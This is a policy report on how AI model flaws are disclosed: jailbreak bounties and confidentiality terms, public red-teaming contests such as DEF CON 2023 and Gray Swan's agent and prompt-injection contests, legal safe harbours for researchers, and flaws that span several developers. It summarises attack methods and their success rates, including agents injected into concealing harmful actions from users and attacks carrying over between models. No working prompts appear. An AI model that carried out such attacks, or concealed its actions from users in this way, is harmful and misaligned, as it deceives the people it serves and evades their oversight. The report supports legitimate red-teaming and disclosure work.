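| A security vulnerability at Anthropic | After Anthropic's written confirmation | Yes |
| A cyberattack jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
| A biology jailbreak of Claude, through the bounty | Only with Anthropic's express consent | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
| A biology jailbreak of an OpenAI model, through the bounty | Her findings fall under a confidentiality agreement | Unclear |

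According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic opened an unpaid HackerOne channel for Fable 5 after the dispute, and researchers can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

Participants in the biology bounties have much less freedom to publish. Anthropic lets them reveal that the programme exists and that they are taking part, but they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent. Anthropic may publish anything they submit. OpenAI stated that a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" in its GPT-5.5 challenge. The ongoing programme that replaced the challenge in July 2026 also requires an NDA, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the terms.

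Researchers can avoid Anthropic's agreement by not joining the bounty. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form through which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that reveals information on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to take such a finding. That overstates the problem at Anthropic, though the company doesn't mention a reward or promise a reply to people who use the form.

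### How much needs to stay secret

Anthropic's only stated reason for its agreement is to protect the programme's confidentiality. A stronger reason is that a working biology jailbreak could give real help to someone who wants to make a weapon, and nobody can take back a published method.

An embargo works when the fix has made the method useless by the time the researcher publishes, but jailbreak fixes are often partial. Suppose a filter blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time. An attacker who knows the prompt and tries it 300 times independently has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. The method may also still work on another company's model, or on downloaded copies that the developer can't update. A condition that covers "even resolved ones" is therefore more reasonable than it first appears.

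Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think publishing an unfixed jailbreak would be dangerous. In AI Frontiers, they propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a set period if there is no fix. Researchers could also inform governments and any other developers whose models have the same flaw.

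Their first objection to the current agreements is that findings may stay hidden indefinitely. A participant who discovers that a jailbreak worked for six months can't tell the public about the delay without the company's consent, even if she leaves out the prompt. The danger of the prompt doesn't justify this restriction. CNAS, for example, reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests. Readers can learn something important about the safeguards from that report without attackers learning what to type.

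Describing a flaw in "general terms" may still help a skilled attacker, because even the name of a trick may be enough of a hint. The agreement could list what a researcher may always publish, such as the model's name, the dates of the report and the fix, and the severity grade. It could also give the developer a fixed time to object to anything further.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that other affected developers may never hear about a jailbreak. They consider it legally ambiguous whether a participant can report her method to a second company, although Anthropic's wording seems to forbid this without consent. The argument for secrecy supports their objection, because if a method is dangerous, leaving it to work on a rival's model is dangerous too. The researcher could tell the rival's safety team without telling the public. More people would then know the method, but they would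 need to know it to block it.

Anthropic already accepts that people may report other kinds of flaw to other organisations. It promises never to restrict such reports about similar security vulnerabilities, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each one separately. It would be strange to make an exception for jailbreaks that help people build biological weapons.

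The last objection is that companies grade the flaws in their own models. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so they have a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and he reports that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one organisation's experience, and testers have their own reasons to want high grades. But a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty cannot check whether her grade was fair, because Anthropic uses an internal rubric and decides according to its "sole criteria and discretion".

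There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a list of the most useful things to ask about biological weapons would help an attacker. The same applies to the finest details of the rubric, but this doesn't justify hiding the criteria altogether. Anthropic has published criteria for cyberattack jailbreaks, although cyberattacks may be easier to discuss openly, since defenders can use much of the same knowledge to repair their software.

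In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and have to include the decision in published totals. The expert could sign the same confidentiality agreement as the researcher, so an appeal wouldn't require anyone to publish the jailbreak.

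## Public contests to find model flaws

A company can meet the fourth commitment by running a contest. All entrants get the same models, tasks and deadline, and judges decide which attempts succeeded. In a standing bounty, researchers usually work at their own pace, and the company may see only the attempts they think are worth reporting. Contest organisers can also record failed attempts, which lets them calculate how often attacks succeed. They can publish much of the data because participants attack test systems that hold no real customers' information.

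Companies run invitation-only challenges on their own models, but the largest contests are open to the public and test models from several developers at once.

### The 2023 event at DEF CON

In August 2023, three nonprofit groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, held the Generative Red Team Challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. All these companies except Hugging Face signed the White House commitments that year.

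The White House had announced the event in May, two months before the first companies signed, so the commitments can't have prompted it. Mislove (2023), who worked in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office had helped design the challenge. He linked the challenge to the companies' promise of security testing by independent experts but did not mention their promise to reward people who report flaws.

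Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides from the organisers, lists them all. Participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make a mistake in arithmetic, invent a US law, or claim that some groups of people are worth less than others. The contest therefore covered false and biased answers, which bounties often exclude. But participants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card and only 191 about whether a model treated questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently.

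Participants who thought they had completed a task submitted the conversation for grading. Independent judges then reviewed the conversations accepted as successes and awarded points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

The slides record 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions, which is a success rate of 15% per conversation or 42% per submission. The slides give 45.39% for submissions, which doesn't match their counts. The three winners had 81% of their submissions accepted, so skill made a difference.

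At the end of August, Mislove wrote that the organisers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models, and would later publish a full report. The organisers planned to release it in February 2024, but it came out in early April, nearly eight months after the event. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) pointed out that the contest covered only text models, not tools that generate images, audio and video.

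According to the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants did well by asking for a story or by sounding like an authority on the subject. People with no bad intentions do the same things, so they may get false answers without realising they steered the model towards them. This finding is useful to developers, and a bounty for attacks could easily miss it.

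The report could not show which company's model was safest, because the organisers did not label the conversations by developer, and because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with filters. Without the labels, the public also could not check whether a company later fixed the flaws participants had found. Employees of Cohere and Google, which both supplied models, were among the report's authors. The authors described their analysis as independent, but all the organisers' partners, including the companies, received the report for review before publication.

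### Contest findings as flaw reports

*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the next year's event as "less flashy and more procedural". According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 people took part over two days and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000 for 200 reports of flaws in OLMo and its safety filter.

A behaviour counted as a flaw only if it contradicted OLMo's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and performance. The organisers deliberately filled the card with claims that OLMo couldn't meet, which gave participants plenty to disprove. The panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card.

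At first the panel rejected reports based on a single example, though many participants came from security, where one working attack is enough to prove a flaw exists. During the first day, the panel began offering $50 for an interesting example and $500 for a systematic flaw. This made it worthwhile to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had ruled that they no longer qualified for the $50 award.

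One security engineer objected to the original standard, benefited from the $50 awards, and was frustrated again when the panel withdrew them for jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate more general failures and went on to win $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting how freely a company gives it out.

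Deciding what counted as harmful was also difficult. An answer might be fine for a curious user but dangerous for someone with bad intentions to have, and some material is illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. The panel could consult legal and other specialists at the event, and volunteers helped participants argue their cases. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without these conversations. For an online programme, they suggest giving researchers reputation scores and publishing examples of successful reports, so that staff don't have to explain the standard to each researcher.

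OLMo's card implied that the model was suitable for all common uses, but a report from a participant with a background in policy research showed the model giving legal advice, some of it invented. The panel immediately updated the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat incidents in which lawyers cited made-up cases in court. That seems optimistic, because the new wording doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice, and a lawyer in a hurry may never read the card.

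AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains every request sent to OLMo during the event, so outside researchers can study the failed attempts as well as the reports.

### Large contests on AI agents

Later contests focused on agents, which can do harm by taking actions as well as by giving bad answers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 simulated settings such as a medical office with private patient records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

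Automated judges gave quick first decisions, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British institute and its US counterpart. This addressed a weakness of company bounties, in which the developer grades flaws in its own model. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. Participants succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rate was much higher with prompt injections (27.1%) than with direct requests in chat (5.7%).

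Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025, limited to prompt injection, with help from the UK institute, the US government's CAISI and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

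In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed the action. By this standard, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results.

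Success rates depend heavily on what the organisers count:

| Contest | Accepted successes | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,702 | 15% of conversations | 42% of submissions |
| Agents, spring 2025 | About 62,000 | 3.4% of attempts | 12.7% of user sessions |
| Prompt injection, late 2025 | 8,648 | 3.2% of attempts | 12.8% of submissions |

The two agent contests used different tasks, models and definitions of success, so their almost identical entries in the table don't mean the agents were equally safe.

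### Whether attacks carried over

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would work on others. They ran 2,679 selected attacks against the contest's 13 models and two others, leaving out screen-based tasks for models that couldn't process images. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

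In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models again tended to work on weaker ones. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Some of this overlap may have arisen because participants could adapt an attack that had succeeded on one model for use on the next. The figures are imprecise because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten.

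The contest's data-sharing rules did not make full use of this result. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and US institutes received all the attacks. An attack found only on Claude might also work on a Google model, but Google would not receive it through the contest. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. This selection was cautious, but it leaves outside researchers without the most informative attacks.

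### What contest results can support

A contest success rate is a poor estimate of how often people will come to harm. In the prompt-injection contest, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the contest didn't let participants adapt an attack over several turns, as a real attacker might, so the figures could also understate the danger.

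In this contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts on each model, without levelling off. A longer contest would probably have found many more, even if the models were no weaker.

A contest's results also depend on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. One participant supplied every example in the largest family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the models might have looked safer. Participants choose to enter, and a contest with cash prizes may attract people who are very different from a company's customers or from the criminals it worries about.

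Organisers can partly correct for this by recruiting people who would not otherwise come. The 2023 event brought in 220 students, many from community colleges. In January 2026, Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, invited more than 80 experts from 14 countries to a contest where they tried to extract secrets from simulated AI applications in English and in regional languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks that exploited how models break text into small units succeeded 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks based on social norms succeeded less often in regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). An English-only contest could not have found this contrast, though IMDA does not explain how far differences between the models affected the figures.

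The developers that sponsor a contest often help choose its tasks. Humane Intelligence led the design of the 2023 tasks in what it called an equal partnership with the model companies, the White House and civil society groups. Anthropic proposed the 2025 prompt-injection contest and commented on its design, and Anthropic's models did best. Participants did not know which models they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people, so this result doesn't mean the contest was biased towards Anthropic. But the choice of tasks can change the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time when operating a screen and 8.9% when using other tools, so its overall failure rate would have been lower in a contest without screen tasks.

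Entering a model in a contest does not oblige a developer to fix anything. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* criticised OpenAI for saying too little about what happens to its red-teaming findings. Red-teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development, according to research by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance summarised in MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. The 2025 agent contest included unreleased models, so at least some developers had a chance to use the results before launch.

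Repeating old attacks on new models can show whether their resistance has improved, even if the developer doesn't disclose what it fixed. Attacks from the prompt-injection contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues didn't establish whether Google had used the contest data, and a model could learn to resist old attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. They planned to add new scenarios each time they ran the contest, and Gray Swan had held it six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same report describes a newer three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give a better idea of the risk to users than tests with the filters turned off.

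## Legal protection for outside researchers

Contest participants have the developers' permission to attack test models. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a public chatbot on her own initiative usually has no such permission, and the terms of service probably forbid it. The developer can close her account and may be able to sue her. If she has broken a criminal law, prosecutors could also charge her, whatever the developer thinks of her work.

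### What a researcher risks

Breach of contract is the most certain legal problem for outside researchers. A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, and anyone who breaks it also breaches the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. The developers often expressed support for independent research but did not make clear when a test would be acceptable.

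The best-documented consequence is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, after he investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users got no refunds, so they could lose hundreds of dollars, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account.

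Southen co-wrote the paper, and he and his colleagues withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common suspensions were. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But the possibility of a ban can deter researchers, who may need the same account for all their other work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accused companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

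A researcher can avoid this risk by downloading an open-weight model and testing it on her own computer, which is one reason so much early work used Meta's Llama 2. But she may then learn little about hosted products, which often have extra filters and far more users.

Computer-misuse law is a less certain threat. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A developer could argue that a jailbreak exceeds authorised access. The researcher could reply that she logged in to her own account and entered text, which is how the product is meant to be used. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated.

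Security researchers have faced claims under this law for work on ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues give a weaker example from generative AI. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself and had not sued anyone for testing a model, but a researcher could reasonably worry that a company would accuse her of the same thing.

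In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne (2025) pointed out in comments to the White House science office that this policy does not explicitly cover AI red-teaming for harms unrelated to security. A researcher who tricks an agent into leaking a file is probably doing security research, but one who shows that a recruitment tool discriminates may not be. The policy also does not stop companies from suing researchers.

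Researchers may also face liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The standard example is the encryption on a DVD, but software is also copyrighted. Section 1201 hampered security researchers enough that they sought an exemption, and AI researchers fear that a developer could describe a login system or a safety filter as such a measure.

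These fears seem to affect what researchers study and share. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they might choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share results only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and people they knew, and it left out anyone the risks had already deterred.

### The copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from Section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful outputs, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing ones. The Justice Department had supported protection for people who test models for bias, according to HackerOne.

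Opponents replied that the proposed wording was so broad it could apply to Blu-ray players, and that the petitioners had not shown which technical measures they needed to bypass. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register, backed the researchers. It thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of what they wanted to do but might prohibit some prompts. It also believed academics who described a chilling effect on their work.

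The Librarian refused the exemption in the final rule, published on 28 October (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights had concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. A developer can close a researcher's account even if copyright law allows the test.

That reasoning partly helps researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The center is an advocacy group with an interest in that reading, but NTIA had reached a similar view of most techniques. A court could still disagree, and a researcher who gets around a login system or an account ban would be in a weaker position than one who only types an unusual prompt.

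The Librarian renewed a separate exemption for security research, but it suits hosted models poorly. It generally requires researchers to work on devices they have lawfully acquired or to get authorisation from the system's owner. A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's servers, so researchers cannot buy it and take it apart as they could a phone. NTIA wanted to model an AI exemption on the security research exemption, without those conditions.

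The Librarian agreed with the Register that AI research deserved attention from Congress and called the exemption process "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

A new round is under way but has not yet changed the law. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office published ten proposed classes of new or expanded exemptions, with the first comments due on 7 December, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The overview describes only the repair proposals and doesn't indicate whether any of the others cover AI research. The security-research exemption is listed in the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical-device repair. Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

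### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two promises that would not require new legislation. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

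A company that gives up its right to sue a researcher still can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The company's authorisation may still help the researcher in a criminal case, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to unauthorised access. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to provide protection from prosecution where appropriate, in a statute or a policy like the Justice Department's.

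The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even when the results go against its interests. It would also arrange independent reviews of research proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and restore accounts it suspended by mistake. The safe harbour addresses the problem that the Copyright Office said an exemption would not solve.

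In return, researchers would accept rules that mostly come from ordinary software security:

- They test only systems that the company has placed in scope.
- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publication would break the law.
- They do not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt services, destroy data or make the product worse for its users.
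- They do not deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, they stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The researcher who sent hidden instructions between two of her own email accounts would meet these conditions if the assistant was in scope and she reported the flaw promptly. If she had sent the instructions to a stranger to test them, she would have broken the privacy rules and lost the protection, even if she meant well.

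### How company policies have changed

In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties, and some had safe harbours. Longpre and colleagues found that these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company that disliked a finding could therefore withdraw the protection after the researcher had relied on it.

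The researchers also compared seven companies' enforcement practices. Only Google and Inflection explained to users how they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. The change suggests that at least one developer did not strongly object to protecting this kind of work.

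Some newer policies still protect only security research. IBM (2025), which signed the White House commitments, defines good-faith research in its safe harbour as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly covers a bug that exposes customer records, but a researcher who gets a model to produce racist answers would have to argue that she found a vulnerability. On its security page, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and encourages "responsible vulnerability research", which also leaves unclear whether racist answers would count.

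The clearest change came from the bounty platform HackerOne, which in January 2026 published a model safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and on HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research. In its explanation of both safe harbours, HackerOne says the AI version covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and tests for unintended outputs. HackerOne also lists the 2024 proposal's follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, among the recommendations it took into account.

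| | Proposal by Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing covered | Any behaviour, including what the usage policy forbids | Model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness |
| Legal action by the company | None against good-faith research | None against good-faith research |
| Terms of use | The company waives terms that forbid the research | Limited exemptions |
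| Claims by other parties | The company makes the researcher's good faith known | The company supports the researcher |
| Account suspensions | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeals and reinstatement | Not among the announced commitments |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides should agree, or look to best practices |

HackerOne's guidance addresses the "sole discretion" problem by advising that a company should not decide on its own that research was in bad faith, and cannot remove the protection retroactively. But it doesn't provide for anyone to settle a dispute if the company and the researcher interpret the best practices differently.

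Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older security safe harbour is on by default for new programmes. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch the AI version off. Researchers can check whether a programme has adopted it by looking for a badge on its page. In its announcement, HackerOne named Anthropic among its customers but did not say which companies had adopted the new text.

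The protection also covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If a small firm builds an email assistant on another developer's model, the firm can promise not to sue a researcher who tests the assistant, but it can't make that promise for the developer, whose terms may forbid the test. The firm would have to support the researcher if the developer made a claim against her, but the announcement doesn't specify whether that includes paying for a lawyer.

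### When a jailbreak is out of scope

In the Edinburgh study of AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI (about 32 of 48) and 18% of those that don't. If the second figure covers the other 120 policies they collected, it adds about 22, so roughly one in five of the 264 vendors offers a safe harbour. The study's statement that unpaid disclosure programmes at least protect researchers from prosecution therefore looks overstated.

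The gap between 67% and 18% doesn't show that companies added safe harbours because of AI, since policies that mention AI are more detailed in general. For example, 65% of them make commitments about how the company will handle reports, compared with 31% of other policies. A company with an experienced security team is probably more likely both to mention AI and to have a lawyer write a safe harbour.

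These detailed policies are also more likely to exclude certain flaws. Piao and colleagues found a list of ineligible flaws in 79% of the policies that mention AI and 41% of those that don't. Few policies mention jailbreaks, and most of those that do exclude them, so a company can promise not to sue anyone who follows its rules and put jailbreaks out of scope in the same policy.

Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a chatbot under a policy like this. She is still protected if the company meant only that it won't pay for jailbreaks, but not if it meant that she shouldn't test for them, because she would then have broken the rules on which her protection depends. She may also be unprotected if the safe harbour covers only "security research", since the company may have excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they aren't security vulnerabilities. The UK Government's 2023 proposals left a similar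 gap.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour fixes the definition, but a company's scope rules can still leave doubt about what is protected. HackerOne says that adopting a safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, which depends on the assets the company has listed. If the company lists its website but not its chatbot, a jailbreak of the chatbot may still be unprotected. A researcher has a much better case if the company lists the chatbot but refuses to pay for jailbreaks, since the safe harbour covers safety bypasses.

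A company could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that its list of excluded flaws affects only payment, and that anyone who tests a listed system in good faith has legal protection. The company would not have to read or reward any more reports.

### Evidence that is illegal to hold

Child sexual abuse material needs separate rules because making or keeping it can be a crime, even for someone who wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even during red-teaming. The risk is greatest with models that generate images or video. A company's safe harbour doesn't protect researchers from prosecution, since the company can't waive criminal law.

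Following the usual advice to keep a record of every output can also expose a researcher to legal risk. Saving an illegal image may be an offence, and attaching it to a report could spread it further. Child-safety experts consulted by the FLARE-AI team raised the danger of accidental distribution.

In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one of 12 existing reporting systems, the AI Incident Database. The forms they examined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had none. They describe cases involving such material as strict-liability cases, meaning that a person may be liable regardless of intent.

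FLARE-AI's opening question about illegal images should keep them out of the reporting system, but a researcher who has reached the form may already have one on her computer. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue clear guidelines for testing models that can produce illegal content and, where appropriate, create a safe harbour for this testing. Without a safe harbour, cautious outside researchers will avoid these tests, and the public will have to rely mainly on developers' assurances.

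### People who pretend to be researchers

A developer that promises not to ban researchers has to tell them apart from people who only claim to be researchers. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack could say she was testing the model's safeguards, and her prompts might look exactly like a real researcher's.

Longpre and colleagues propose basing the legal safe harbour on people's conduct. Anyone could test a model, but they would be protected only if they could later show that they had followed the rules. A person who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital, or demanded money to keep a flaw quiet, would have broken the rules and would not be protected. This approach is convincing for lawsuits because they are brought after the conduct in question.

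The argument is less convincing for account access, because the damage may be done before anyone reviews the case. If a model gives a user working instructions for a biological weapon, the developer can close the account the next day but can't take back the instructions. A developer therefore has good reason to block some requests immediately, even if the user is probably honest.

One proposal is for universities, nonprofits or government bodies to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the one responsible. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares resources from AI developers and other organisations with researchers. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in social media, as the intermediary for independent research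 on Meta's user data.

Prior approval would spare developers from judging every applicant. But a developer could choose only a few friendly partners, as the paper acknowledges, and leave out the organisations most critical of it. Prior approval would also be slow for someone who discovers a flaw by accident and has no university to vouch for them.

The other solution is to let developers suspend suspicious accounts but require them to explain their decisions, offer an independently reviewed appeal, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. This protects people without institutional connections and lets developers act quickly. A slow appeal could still ruin a study, because a researcher who gets her account back after two months may find that the developer has replaced the model she was testing.

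Developers could require prior approval for research on biological weapons and similar subjects, where a single answer might do serious harm, and rely on appeals for tests of bias, false answers and most other flaws. Far fewer researchers would then need permission before starting work.

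## Flaws that affect several developers at once

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can fix only its own model, but the same jailbreak may also work on rivals' models and on other companies' products that use any of these models. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, attacks that succeeded against the most robust model often worked on the others too. One likely reason is that developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, which leaves similar weaknesses.

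Flaws also spread because developers sell access to their models. A flaw in one model could turn up in dozens of products that use the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

A company that builds on someone else's model can add flaws of its own. Retell AI, for example, sells a service that creates human-sounding voice agents using OpenAI's models. In *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon warned that the agents had too many permissions and too few safeguards, so attackers could use them for large phishing campaigns. OpenAI could train its models to refuse more of the attackers' requests, but only Retell could take permissions away from its agents.

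### One jailbreak and four companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets developer A's model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The jailbreak also works on models from developers B and C, and in a homework app that runs on A's model. She needs to send at least four reports, one to each developer and one to the company behind the app. If she also wants a coordinating body to look for other affected companies and a public database to record the flaw, she needs to send six. Zhu and colleagues think that a flaw like this should often go to a dozen or more organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or longer.

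A researcher who finds a jailbreak for developer A's model may well report it only to A, even if it also works on models from developers B and C, because A's model is the only one she has tested. A then has little commercial reason to warn B and C. The FLARE-AI paper (Longpre et al.) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A may not even know its rivals are affected, since trying the jailbreak on B's model would probably break B's terms of use.

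A's repair might not protect the homework app either. If A adds a filter to its own chat website, the filter may not screen requests that the app sends through the API. If A releases a retrained version of the model, an app whose owner has kept the old version remains vulnerable until the owner switches.

Even if the researcher reports the jailbreak to all four companies, some may not fix it. B may exclude jailbreaks from its programme, C may want details that weren't required on A's form, and the app's owner may have no reporting channel. If each company independently has a 70% chance of acting on the report, the chance that all four act is 24%. If the researcher found the jailbreak through A's bounty, a confidentiality agreement may also stop her from telling the other three.

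The companies will also finish their repairs at different times. Suppose A needs a week and C needs three months. If the researcher publishes after A's repair, attackers get a method that still works on C's model. If she waits for everyone, the slowest company controls the publication date. Someone needs to agree on a single date with all four, and a researcher working alone has little influence over any of them.

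### What the coordinating bodies do

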